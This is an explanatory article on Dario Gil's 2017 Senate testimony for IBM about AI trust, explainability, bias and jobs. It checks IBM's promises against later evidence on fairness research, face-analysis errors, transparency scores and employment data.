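# Dario Gil's 2017 Senate testimony for IBM on trust, transparency and jobs in AI

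## What was the 2017 hearing, and whom did Dario Gil speak for?

On 12 December 2017 Dario Gil, a vice president at IBM, testified to a United States Senate subcommittee about artificial intelligence (AI), the techniques that let computers do work that otherwise takes human intelligence. He described how IBM's customers used AI, how people could come to trust it, how it would change jobs and what he hoped government would do. According to the printed record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Digital Decision-Making* (2019), Senator Ted Cruz said at the hearing that he had chaired the first congressional hearing on AI only a little over a year before.

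The hearing, "Digital Decision-Making: The Building Blocks of Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence", took place before the Senate commerce committee's Subcommittee on Communications, Technology, Innovation, and the Internet. The senators meant to examine AI's benefits for the economy, how developers build the underlying algorithms, and what practices would ensure proper use, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Committee Announces Hearing to Examine the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, chaired the hearing and opened by calling consumer trust fundamental to the technology's success. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party, then the Democrats), was warier. He said AI could be a "black box" and that government should not buy or use a system if it could not explain what the system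 does.

Four other witnesses testified. Cindy Bethel, who develops robots for police teams and for therapy, came from Mississippi State University, in the chairman's home state. Daniel Castro represented the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Victoria Espinel was chief executive of BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies. Edward Felten was a professor of computer science and public affairs at Princeton University.

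IBM is a member of Espinel's association, so two of the five witnesses, Gil and Espinel, spoke for organisations with a stake in IBM's business. Nobody on the panel came from a trade union or a civil rights group, though the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, sent a letter for the record. The two academics, Bethel and Felten, were independent of the industry but disagreed little with Gil on regulation. Bethel wanted light regulation, and Felten saw no need for special rules for AI.

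### Gil's post and his testimony

Gil's title was Vice President, AI and IBM Q. IBM Q was the company's programme in quantum computing, which uses the physics of very small things to attempt calculations that ordinary computers cannot do. He did not yet head IBM's laboratories, but had become director of IBM Research by 17 January 2019, when Harwood (2019) introduced him with that title in *Discovery Park welcomes IBM’s Dario Gil*.

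Gil is a Spanish-born engineer with a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a speciality in nanotechnology. In his account of his career in the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Griffith and Gil Nominations* (2026), he gives most prominence to May 2016, when he and his IBM team put the first quantum computer online for outside users. President Trump appointed him in 2020 to the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, and he later chaired the board. He has been under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy since September 2025 and, according to the biography *Hon. Darío Gil*, also directs the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for using AI in research.

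In 2017, though, he spoke for IBM, and mostly said "we". When Senator Tom Udall asked the panel about privacy, Gil replied "from the perspective of IBM" that clients owned both their data and whatever AI found in it.

Gil's testimony has three parts. He read an oral statement of about five minutes, which gave a short history of AI and touched on jobs and trust, and then took questions. He had also filed a prepared statement several times as long, which contained the customer stories, the forecasts about work and a summary of IBM's principles, the commitments on AI that the company had issued that January. After the hearing, four senators sent him further questions, and the committee printed his written answers in an appendix.

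The written answers contain the most specific commitments, largely because the senators asked more specific questions. That makes them more useful than the five-minute speech for holding IBM to its word. Gary Peters of Michigan asked how IBM was applying its principles, and how it would stop a system that keeps learning after its release from picking up unacceptable behaviour. The prepared statement had offered little on that beyond a promise of research. In reply, Gil described algorithms for removing bias from training data and behavioural limits that only humans could change. He also wrote that IBM puts no "backdoors" in its products for any government agency.

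### The technique behind the testimony

Most of the AI Gil described learns from examples. In ordinary programming, a person writes the algorithm, or the rules a computer follows, while in machine learning the computer builds a model from sample data. The IBM scientist Arthur Samuel coined the term "machine learning" in 1959. In *Testimony of Dario Gil*, Gil (2017) used photographs of cars to show how it works.

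People first label each photograph in a large collection "car" or "no car". The computer then feeds each picture, as a long list of numbers, into an artificial neural network, a set of simple processing units loosely modelled on brain cells and arranged in layers. Deep learning uses networks with many layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a new number to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for "car". The weights are arbitrary at first, so the score is worthless. After each batch of pictures, the training program compares the scores with the labels and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds, the network can usually pick out cars in photographs that were not in the collection.

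Researchers had worked on such networks for about six decades. Gil said progress had taken so long because digitised data and computing power were scarce, and he credited the recent advances to abundant data and faster processors.

Training does not produce reasons for the network's outputs, however. The finished network is a mass of weights, and normally no single weight stands for "has wheels". This raises the concern of explainability, the degree to which a person can be told why an AI system gave a particular output. Explainability hardly matters for cars in photographs. Gil's example was a doctor who relies on AI for a diagnosis or a course of treatment and may have to justify it to a regulator or in a liability dispute. Publishing the code would not necessarily help the doctor. Felten (2017) pointed out in *Written Testimony of Edward W. Felten* that even a system's designers may struggle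 to understand the finer points of how it works.

The network also depends entirely on its examples. If they include no pickup trucks, it may well miss pickup trucks. When the examples are people, this weakness becomes bias, meaning systematic error or unfairness in a system's outputs that disadvantages a group. Felten described several ways this can happen. A system that learns to imitate past human decisions will probably copy any prejudice in them. One that learns mostly from one group's data may work badly for everyone else. Even with ideal data, statistical quirks can favour large groups over small ones. Gil added that people can misread or misreport a sound result.

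The witnesses used "narrow AI" to mean systems built for particular tasks; a network that finds cars, for example, cannot prepare a tax return. General AI would be able to do the full range of human cognitive work. Felten saw no clear technical path to it and advised policymakers to concentrate on narrow AI for at least the next decade. Gil agreed. He told Senator Todd Young that general AI was "decades away at best", and that talk of its effect on jobs therefore came across as alarmist. But he told Cruz that practitioners would all say "20-plus years", and that this was scientists' code for having no idea.

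The two answers are hard to reconcile, since people who have no idea when something will arrive cannot rule out that it will arrive soon. Gil's tone had changed by April 2025, when he told the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee at his nomination hearing that the pace of progress in AI was unlike anything he had seen in a career of more than 25 years.

### Watson

IBM built Watson to answer questions in ordinary English, and it became famous in 2011 by beating two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The company then used the name for a range of AI services for businesses, the product line behind Gil's testimony. Gil called Watson the best-known AI platform of its kind.

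Gil's prepared statement gave five examples of commercial use. Security analysts used Watson to search software vulnerabilities and the more than 70,000 research papers and blog posts published each year for relevant threats. At H&R Block, a tax preparation chain, Watson suggested deductions and credits while an employee went through the return with the client. The florist 1-800-Flowers had a Watson chatbot that asked customers about the occasion and the recipient before recommending a gift. Gil gave no measured results for these three uses.

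Gil gave figures for a winery and a retailer. IBM's research division had a program called PAIRS, which combined large amounts of geographical data to forecast weather and irrigation needs. IBM researchers worked with the Gallo winery to turn this into a precision irrigation method and a prototype system, which Gil said let Gallo use 20 percent less water per pound of grapes. The retailer, which Gil described only as "a major American retailer," used IBM's predictive models to decide which of about a thousand stores should fill each online order. Over eight days that included Black Friday and Cyber Monday, it handled more than 4 million orders and saved 19 percent per order compared with the year before, or $7.5 million in all.

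These are IBM's own figures, and Gil cited no study for either. The retailer's numbers are consistent with one another. $7.5 million over 4 million orders is a little under $1.90 each, which would put the previous year's cost at roughly $10 an order. But a comparison with the year before cannot separate the effect of the models from that of new shipping rates or a different mix of goods. For Gallo, Gil did not say how much land the trial covered, how many seasons it ran or what the winery had been doing before. It is also unclear how much of this involved Watson, because Gil introduced the whole list as a look at Watson in use but credited the water savings to PAIRS and the retailer's savings to "our predictive models".

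None of the five examples came from medicine, where IBM had promoted Watson most ambitiously. But when Wicker asked which industries stood to gain, Gil mentioned health care, since no single doctor could master all the documents and genetic data that bear on a case. IBM was already using roughly that argument to sell Watson for Oncology, which it had developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to recommend treatments for cancer patients.

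In July 2018 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz reported for the health news site STAT that IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations from Watson for Oncology. Their report drew on internal IBM presentations from the summer of 2017, some months before Gil testified. IBM's staff put much of the blame on the system's training, in which engineers and doctors had used a small number of invented patients instead of real patients' records. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics business of Watson Health, its medical division, to the investment firm Francisco Partners. IBM still uses the Watson name for watsonx, a set of AI tools for businesses that it introduced in 2023.

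Watson for Oncology is an awkward case for Gil's testimony because it was built the way he said AI should be, to advise doctors and leave the decision to them. A doctor who knows better can reject a bad recommendation, which protects patients but doesn't make the recommendation useful.

Gil's argument started from that division of labour. He said AI would do most good by helping people with complex tasks they could not manage alone, and that it should not replace their judgement. People would use such help only if they trusted it, and he compared this trust to their trust in a car's brakes, which rests on testing and experience. They would also need new skills, some of them for technical jobs that do not require a full college degree. He said government should keep up public investment and policy support, the "twin pillars" he credited with half a century of American leadership in technology.

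## How did Gil say AI could be made trustworthy, and has IBM delivered?

Gil wanted people to trust AI as they already trust their car's brakes, the computers that guide laser eye surgery and the autopilots that fly their planes. He said AI would have to earn that trust the same way, through training, exhaustive testing and experience. Doctors and some other users would also need the AI to give reasons for its conclusions.

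The comparison works best for machines with a fixed design and an obvious way of failing. Engineers know what a brake has to do, and one that has stopped the car in a thousand tests will very probably stop it tomorrow. Nobody can write down everything that makes someone a good candidate for a loan, so people who test a lending system check a sample of cases and hope that later applicants resemble it. A good average can hide a high error rate in a small group. Mistakes are also harder to notice in use. A driver notices at once when the brakes fail, but a bank that wrongly turns someone down never sees that person repay, so its records don't show the mistake. And if a system keeps learning after its release, it soon differs a little from the version engineers tested.

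Gil conceded part of this in his written answer to Senator Peters. He wrote that some principles of safe design carry over to AI, others need adapting, and engineers will have to invent new ones. He did not mention outside inspection, although federal agencies regulate car brakes, surgical lasers and autopilots.

In the same answer, Gil described two lines of research on explainability. IBM was trying to improve the accuracy of models that people can read directly, such as decision trees, which reach a result through a chain of simple questions. It was also looking for ways to interpret deep neural networks. A doctor can follow each step of a decision tree and see the actual reasons for its result. An explanation of a deep network is usually a simplified account of a calculation nobody can follow, and it may be wrong.

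### What IBM promised

Gil gave IBM's principles in four short lines in his prepared statement. He worded them more fully in his answer to Peters, in the printed record, and most of that wording is specific enough to check.

| Subject | What IBM promised | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To design AI that extends human abilities and stays under human control | Whether IBM and its customers use AI to assist staff or to replace them |
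| Transparency | To make clear when and why its products use AI, what expertise informs them and how IBM trained them | What IBM publishes about its models and products |
| Client data | To use clients' data only with their agreement and for the purposes in the contract, and to give no government agency source code or encryption keys for getting at it | Contracts, audits and court cases |
| Skills | To help students, workers and citizens learn to work with AI | How many people IBM trains, and what jobs they get |

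The purpose principle also includes a forecast that AI systems will not realistically attain consciousness or "independent agency", which IBM cannot keep or break as it could a promise.

None of the principles commits IBM to accuracy or fairness. Gil treated fairness as a matter of research, but he made a bolder claim about it than about anything in the table. He wrote that IBM had algorithms that could remove bias from training data, so that any system learning from the data "does not discriminate against protected groups". He also said IBM was working on using blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, to make AI systems auditable. That could show whether someone had tampered with the data, but not whether the data were fair originally.

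### Schatz and the feedback loop

Senator Schatz told the panel that society could "enshrine" its worst problems in datasets, and he was not persuaded that programmers could fix the resulting bias. He also worried that the people building AI systems were mostly white men. Felten agreed that technology was only part of the answer, saying it could provide tools that institutions then had to use.

Gil began by discussing unrepresentative data, but Schatz interrupted to say that data could be "empirically valid" and still do harm. His example was Ferguson, the Missouri city where a police officer had killed Michael Brown in 2014. Schatz said that if police are sent where a predictive system directs them, based on where crimes have been recorded, "you find more and more crime, and it spins and spins". He thought an algorithm would make the bias more permanent than individual sheriffs' judgement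 would.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Eastside and Westside have the same amount of crime, but police have patrolled Eastside more heavily, so their records show 60 crimes there and 40 in Westside. The department has ten patrols, and each finds five crimes a month wherever it goes. If the software assigns patrols in proportion to the records, six go to Eastside and find 30 crimes, while four go to Westside and find 20. The totals are now 90 and 60. Eastside still has 60 percent of recorded crime, and that share will stay the same for as long as the department uses the software.

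Matters would get worse if the software followed a more aggressive rule and sent eight patrols to whichever district has the longer record. Each month, 40 crimes would be added to Eastside's record and ten to Westside's. Eastside's share of recorded crimes would reach 67 percent after one month and 72 percent after three, and keep climbing towards 80, even though every recorded crime really happened.

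Gil's diagnosis fits this case in one sense, since the records show where the police looked rather than where the crime was. But collecting more data the same way would not help. If someone had kept track of the patrols, an analyst could expose the error by dividing crimes found by patrols sent, which gives five crimes per patrol in both districts. In real cases, patrols differ in how much they find, and residents report many crimes themselves, which weakens the feedback loop.

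The problem was already known. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a predictive policing algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent officers mainly to the neighbourhoods where police already recorded most drug crime, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city.

Gil did not answer the point about the loop. Instead, he talked about variables that the law forbids a system to use, and said data scientists had ways to make predictions without them. Schatz interrupted again to ask, if a vendor will not show how its algorithm works and it contains census block data and other things police may not use, "how do we even know?" Schatz then turned to Espinel. Gil had little more than a minute left when he began, so he hardly had a fair chance to explain the research he had in mind.

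### Repairing the data

Some of that research was already public. In *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017) described an IBM method that fits the claim Gil later made to Peters. They also explained that deleting race or sex from the data is not enough, because other variables stand in for the missing one. American lenders once refused mortgages in postcodes where mostly minorities lived, a practice called redlining, and a model trained on those decisions can learn the same pattern from postcodes even when the data omits race. Deleting the race column may also conceal the problem, since an auditor can no longer compare the groups.

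The IBM method changes the data instead. Take a set of past loan decisions. Each record has a protected attribute *D*, such as race, other information *X*, such as a credit score, and an outcome *Y*, approved or refused. The method looks for a rule that turns *X* and *Y* into repaired versions, written with hats, and leaves *D* alone. In outline, it solves this problem:

$$\min\ \Delta(p_{\hat X,\hat Y},\,p_{X,Y})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\left|\frac{p(\hat Y=y\mid D=d)}{p_T(y)}-1\right|\le\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}[\delta\mid d,x,y]\le c$$

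The method minimises Δ, the difference between the overall pattern of the repaired data and that of the original, so that a model trained on the repaired data will still be useful to the bank. The first constraint limits discrimination. If the target approval rate is 50 percent and ε is 0.1, every group's approval rate in the repaired data must lie between 45 and 55 percent. The second constraint limits the expected change, δ, to any one person's record, and can rule out particular changes, such as turning a very low credit score into a very high one.

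Without that second limit, the program could solve the problem by replacing each applicant's record with one drawn at random from the whole population. Every group would then have the same approval rate and the overall pattern would not change, but the bank would be judging people on somebody else's record.

Calmon and colleagues tested the method on reoffending and census data, and reported that they could control discrimination, distortion and loss of usefulness together. IBM later added the method to AI Fairness 360, a free toolkit, so other people could use this part of Gil's research.

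It does not support his claim that no system trained on the repaired data will discriminate. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, lists the guarantee as covering the dataset, not the model's outcomes. The IBM researchers could extend the guarantee to outcomes only by assuming that the model predicts the repaired data well and, in the simplest case, has access to the protected attribute. They acknowledged that using the attribute may count as "disparate treatment", the legal term for basing decisions on it directly. That is a problem for Gil's answer to Schatz, which concerned attributes the law forbids a system to use.

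Someone also has to choose the target. Where the researchers needed one in their tests, they used the original overall rate, and they warned that this might perpetuate bias already in the data. In the policing example, the method could force the two districts' crime figures together. The records alone cannot show whether crime is equal in the two districts, so this would be right only because equal crime is a premise of the example.

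### Systems that keep learning

When Peters asked about systems that learn after their release, Gil first said that products at the time learned only within one narrow task. For more capable systems, he proposed behavioural constraints that a system would learn from data or simulations before anyone used it. Only humans could change these constraints, which would take priority over whatever the system later learned by pursuing rewards.

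Gil named no paper. The closest published version is *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (2018), by IBM researchers Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues. It describes a system that repeatedly chooses one option from several, such as a film to recommend, and receives a reward, such as the viewer's rating, only for the option it chose. Before the system is put to use, a teacher goes through examples with it and marks each choice as allowed or not. From these, the system learns to estimate how acceptable a new choice would be. Once in use, it gets no more feedback on acceptability but continues to learn about rewards.

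For each option, the system multiplies the expected reward by a weight between 0 and 1, which the designer sets, and the estimated acceptability by whatever remains. It adds the two and picks the option with the highest total. (It draws both estimates at random from a range that reflects its uncertainty, so it sometimes tries options it knows little about.)

This matches Gil's description, except that the constraint does not always take priority over the reward. Suppose a violent film has an expected reward of 0.9 and an acceptability of 0.2, while a milder one has 0.3 and 0.7. With a weight of 0.5 on reward, the violent film scores higher, at 0.55 to 0.50. With a weight of 0.25, the milder film scores much higher. A constraint that took priority would rule out the violent film whatever its reward.

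Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the system on film ratings, with rules they had made up about which genres suited which age groups. After 100,000 randomly chosen teaching examples, it broke the rules this often in 50,000 recommendations, averaged over five runs:

| Weight on reward | Rules broken |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 212 |
| 0.75 | 2,417 |
| 1 | 27,654 |

At 0.25, the system also collected slightly more reward than one that was given the rules explicitly. But with only 5,000 examples, it did not learn the rules well enough, so it broke them 177 times even when it ignored rewards completely.

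The other test concerned warfarin, a blood thinner that is hard to dose. The researchers gave some patients two invented characteristics and made it a rule that nobody with both should get the drug. This rule conflicted with the system's reward, which was for picking the correct dose. With a weight of 0.25 and 50,000 teaching examples, the system made about 1,500 errors in 20,000 trials, or one in 13, while a system with the explicit rule made none.

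When people can state a rule, programming it in is safer than teaching it by example. Gil's example of a factory robot that cannot touch a worker involves such a rule. Teaching by example is for rules nobody can write down in full, but the system may then fail on a case unlike any of its examples. The film test hardly explored this risk, because it used new films but the same viewers and genre labels as the training. If a parent has marked only horror films as unsuitable, the system has learned little about how to treat a gruesome documentary. It gets no feedback on its constraints once in use, so it could keep recommending such films until a person noticed. The researchers suggested letting it ask for guidance as it works, but left that to future research.

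### IBM's record

IBM's face analysis software was already on sale when Gil testified. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had tested it in spring 2017 for their paper *Gender Shades* (2018), along with products from Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. They measured how often each product got a person's sex wrong in 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. IBM's error rate was 12.1 percent overall, but it was 0.3 percent for lighter-skinned men and 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women.

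The comparison with brakes is weak because a customer who tested the product mainly on white men would have found it almost perfect. If IBM did test it exhaustively, either the tests missed that it failed on one in three darker-skinned women or IBM sold it anyway.

IBM released a new version in 2018 and reported an error rate of about 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women on a similar set of photographs. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the original test that August for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), they found an error rate of 17.0 percent, half the original rate but far above Microsoft's 1.5 percent and Face++'s 4.1 percent. IBM said in June 2020 that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software.

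In January 2019 IBM also tried to address the shortage of varied training data. It offered researchers studying fairness a dataset called "Diversity in Faces", which contained about a million photographs from Flickr annotated with facial measurements, skin colour and estimates of age and sex. Two months later NBC News reported that people in the pictures had not agreed to this use. The photographers had published the images under licences that allowed reuse, but such licences cover copyright, not the consent of the people photographed. IBM said people could opt out, though NBC found it almost impossible to get pictures removed. Illinois residents sued IBM in 2020 under the state's biometric data law.

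None of this broke the promise on data that Gil had described to the Senate, because IBM had promised to respect its clients' data, and the people on Flickr whose faces it used to improve its technology were not clients.

IBM has done much better on transparency. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave IBM 95 points out of 100 for its Granite 3.3 model. The 13 companies averaged about 41, and Writer came second with 72. IBM received all 34 points for disclosures about how it built the model, including its data, computing power and costs. It was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data, and the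 only one to publish a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. The transparency principle covers training methods, so this is good evidence that IBM has kept a substantial part of it.

IBM had scored 64 the year before, but the researchers had since replaced more than half of the indicators, so the higher score is not directly comparable with the old one. IBM was also one of seven companies that wrote their own reports for the index. These companies scored about twice as high on average as those the researchers had to assess from public sources, partly because writing a report let them disclose new information. Wan and colleagues also give a company a point if it says it lacks a piece of information and names who holds it. IBM said it lacked key information on how customers use its models, yet scored 80 percent on usage data.

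The index measures disclosure, so a company can earn a point by publishing a bad result. IBM reported that Granite 3.0, an earlier version of its model, scored 0.85 for its handling of discriminatory content, on a scale where higher is better. It would have earned the same point for 0.40. No indicator covers whether a patient or a loan applicant can get an explanation of a particular decision. The nearest one covers whether users can see the intermediate text a model generates before its answer. The rest of what Gil described has no comparable measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found that the standardised data needed to track fairness or explainability over time do not exist.

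## What did Gil predict for jobs, and what has happened?

Gil told the senators that AI would change most jobs, that total employment would keep growing, and that workers would earn more for the work AI didn't do. These predictions are easier to check than his claims about fairness, because employers keep payroll records.

In his prepared statement, Gil treated an occupation as a bundle of tasks. A tax preparer, for example, interviews clients, looks up rules, fills in forms and reassures people who are afraid of an audit. AI automates some of these tasks, and employers reorganise the rest. Gil thought workers would provide "the greatest value" in the remaining tasks and earn more as a result. He also predicted that total employment would grow, as he said it had after earlier technologies, though he cited no study of that history. His argument assumes that AI always leaves some tasks for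 people. General AI might not, but Gil thought it was decades away.

Gil wrote that "very few occupations disappear", but in his oral statement, as printed in the record, he allowed for "the disappearance of some occupations". The two versions differ mostly in emphasis. Neither is much of a prediction about jobs, since an occupation can lose nine-tenths of its workers without disappearing.

### When automation costs jobs

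Suppose 100 people make 100 units of something a day, and AI cuts the labour needed for each unit by 40 percent. Sixty people can now make the same 100 units. To keep all 100 people busy, the firm has to sell about 167 units (100 divided by 0.6), or 67 percent more. Even if sales rise by 40 percent, the firm needs only 84 people, and 16 lose their jobs.

Whether sales rise enough depends on how far the price falls and how strongly customers respond. Economists call the strength of the response the elasticity of demand, ε. If it is constant, and the price goes from *P*₀ to *P*₁, employment goes from *L*₀ to *L*₁ as follows:

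$$\frac{L_1}{L_0}=0.6\times\left(\frac{P_1}{P_0}\right)^{-\varepsilon}$$

If wages are the firm's only cost and it passes on the whole saving, the price falls by 40 percent. Employment then stays the same if the elasticity of demand is 1, meaning customers buy more but spend the same total as before. If wages are only half the cost, the price falls by 20 percent at most, and the elasticity has to be about 2.3 to keep employment the same. The price falls even less if the firm keeps some of the saving as profit or spends it on the AI.

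Tax preparation is hard to reconcile with Gil's forecast, because a household files one federal return a year however cheap the help becomes. Software may be different, because companies put up with many clumsy processes that they would automate if programming cost less. Clients who save money on tax preparation will also spend it on something else, which gives work to other people. This spending is the best support for Gil's forecast, which was about total employment rather than any particular trade. But the tax preparer may not be able to do the new jobs, which may also be in another town.

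The remaining tasks need not pay more, either. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen explain in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), drawing on work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, that pay depends on whether the technology takes over the expert or the inexpert part of a job. If AI does a translator's formatting and leaves the difficult passages, pay may rise even as employment falls, because fewer people can do the remaining work. Pay will probably fall if AI does the translating instead, since almost anyone can do the formatting that is left.

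Senator Peters asked whether AI would further concentrate industries by favouring firms that could afford it, a problem that could remain even if employment held up. He said that industries were already concentrating in fewer companies, which held down wages and discouraged new businesses. Castro replied mainly about jobs, saying that Amazon used AI more than anyone and was growing faster than anyone, and that people notice job losses more than job creation. Peters said he was also worried about income inequality. Espinel hoped small businesses would get AI too, but Peters thought it "simply not realistic" for a family shop to have a system like Amazon's.

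Gil did not join in. He came closest to the subject in his oral statement, when he said IBM's new laboratory with MIT would study how to spread AI's benefits more widely. His argument about tasks leaves out the owners of the business. If the firm in the example keeps its price and output the same, it needs 40 fewer workers, and the savings on wages go to its owners and the company that sold it the AI.

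### New collar jobs and P-TECH

Gil also expected AI to create new kinds of work. Citing an Accenture study of more than 1,000 large companies, he described "trainers", who would write scripts for chatbots, label data and teach systems to show compassion. "Explainers" would tell people how a system had reached its conclusion, and correct it when it was wrong. He said the country would also need far more cybersecurity professionals. Some of the new jobs would be what IBM calls "new collar", meaning skilled technical work that does not require a four-year degree.

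Senator Maggie Hassan asked Gil in writing how AI would affect the shortage of cybersecurity staff. He replied that AI could do many of the "rote tasks typically performed by low-level analysts", so that people could investigate far more alerts. This fits his forecast of more cybersecurity jobs if there is enough extra work, and he had said that most organisations could not keep up with the threats they faced. It fits less well for beginners. People usually become senior analysts by working as junior ones first, and someone without a four-year degree is most likely to start in a junior post. An employer could hire more analysts overall and still have few openings for new collar workers.

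In its principles, IBM promised to help people acquire skills, and Gil's main example was P-TECH, a type of school that IBM developed with New York City's schools and the City University of New York. The first one opened in Brooklyn in 2011. Students enter in ninth grade, at about 14, and can stay for six years. They take college classes alongside high school ones, get internships and mentoring from an employer, and can leave with a high school diploma and a free associate's degree, which normally takes two years of college. IBM gave students who completed the degree at the Brooklyn school priority for entry-level jobs.

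The research organisation MDRC evaluated seven of the New York schools. The city's admissions system offered places partly by lottery, so researchers could compare applicants who won a place with those who lost. The study covered 3,161 students, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *P-TECH 9–14 Schools*, and those who lost the lottery went to 399 different high schools.

Rosen, Alterman and colleagues reported in *P-TECH 9-14 Pathways to Success* (2023) that 13 percent of the winners had a college degree seven years after starting ninth grade, compared with 8 percent of the losers. The gain was mainly among young men, with 13 percent of winners and 3 percent of losers earning degrees. Young women earned degrees at about the same rate in both groups. Winners were 38 percentage points more likely to have done an internship, and 46 percent of them took a college class during high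 school, compared with 20 percent of the losers. The share who finished high school in four years did not differ significantly between the groups. High school cost about 17 percent more per student for the winners, and the extra degrees justified the cost for one year's entrants but not for the next year's.

The gain in degrees is credible because the study used a lottery, and the gain is large for young men. Still, about seven in eight lottery winners had no degree after seven years. That share should fall, since more than half of the students in the study were still in college when the study ended.

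Employers offered the other schools less than IBM had offered the first. According to MDRC's full report, most of these employers do not promise jobs to graduates, and most can take only three to five interns a year. Many students instead interned through a city summer jobs programme, sometimes in fields unrelated to their studies.

Nobody yet knows whether the degrees led to better pay. MDRC is studying graduates' early earnings in several states, according to its page on *P-TECH Postsecondary Outcomes*. Results from ASAP, a CUNY programme that gives community college students money and advice, suggest caution. Fourteen years after one trial began, 57.7 percent of the students offered ASAP had a degree, compared with 50 percent of the rest, but researchers found no clear effect on annual earnings in New York State, according to CCRC (2026), a research centre on community colleges. A version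 of the programme in Ohio did raise earnings, as noted by Arnold Ventures (2026), a foundation that has supported ASAP's expansion.

P-TECH is for teenagers. Felten told the senators that the harder questions were about adults who lose their jobs, and Gil offered no comparable programme for them in his prepared statement.

### Taxing automation

Gil opposed taxing automation, which Bill Gates had promoted earlier in 2017. He said such a tax would "only penalize technological progress" and make America less competitive. The argument is that if a country taxes useful machines, its firms will buy fewer of them and may lose business to foreign rivals.

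The best reply is that American tax law already favours machines. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the effective tax rate was more than 25 percent on labour and about 5 percent on equipment and software after the 2017 tax reform, which Congress passed eight days after Gil testified.

Suppose that, before tax, a worker can do a job for $100 and a machine can do it for $110. With taxes of 25 and 5 percent, the worker costs the employer $125 and the machine $115.50. The employer buys the machine, though it is more expensive before tax, and someone is out of work because of the tax difference. A tax that reversed this decision would not penalise progress. If the machine could do the job for $60, the employer would buy it even under equal tax rates, and Gil's objection to taxing it would be much stronger.

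Tax officials would struggle to tell the two machines apart, or to decide whether a spreadsheet counts as automation. Acemoglu and his colleagues would prefer to narrow the gap between the tax rates on labour and capital, and treat a tax on automation as a second-best option. Narrowing the gap avoids most of Gil's objection, but he did not discuss the existing gap.

### IBM's own workforce

IBM has used AI both to replace staff and to change what they do. According to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said in 2023 that the company would pause or slow hiring for roles AI could fully automate, and that AI might replace up to 30 percent of certain functions. In May 2025 Krishna told *The Wall Street Journal* that AI had taken over the work of several hundred human resources employees. IBM's AskHR system handled 94 percent of the department's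 routine tasks, Shibu reported in *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO* (2025).

Krishna added that IBM's total employment had gone up because the savings had paid for more programmers and salespeople. That would mean Gil's forecast had come true at IBM. But Krishna's claim is hard to reconcile with IBM's annual reports, which list 282,200 employees at the end of 2023 and 270,300 at the end of 2024. He may have meant a different period.

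That autumn he said IBM would probably hire more graduates over the next 12 months than it had in the past few years. About a week later IBM announced layoffs of a "low single-digit percentage" of its staff, as Fore reported in *IBM’s CEO admits Gen Z’s hiring nightmare is real* (2025). Each percentage point would be about 2,700 people. IBM said new hires would keep its American headcount roughly flat.

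In February 2026 IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year. Nickle LaMoreaux, its head of human resources, said AI could do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years earlier, so companies had to rewrite them, according to Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026). Junior developers at IBM now spend less time coding and more time with clients, and junior human resources staff step in when a chatbot cannot handle a request, according to Business Report's *IBM bets on young talent as AI reshapes the workforce*. This is very close to what Gil described, in which AI takes over some tasks and the employer rearranges the rest. The number of jobs this adds depends on how many entry-level workers IBM had been hiring before.

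### Young workers

The best recent national evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used its records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how far language models could take over or speed up their tasks, divided them into five groups, and measured how employment had changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

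Gil's forecast about total employment has held up so far. Employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The sample includes only firms that survived throughout, so it probably overstates growth. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employers reduced the number of young workers mainly by hiring fewer of them, not by dismissing more.

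Whether AI augments workers or replaces them seems to matter, as Gil thought it would. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguished the two using data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to the AI. It did not fall in the same way where people mostly use AI to help them do the work, although later usage data gave more mixed results.

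The higher pay that Gil expected has not appeared. Base pay changed in much the same way in occupations exposed to AI as in others. But the records leave out bonuses and stock, which are largest in some of the most exposed jobs.

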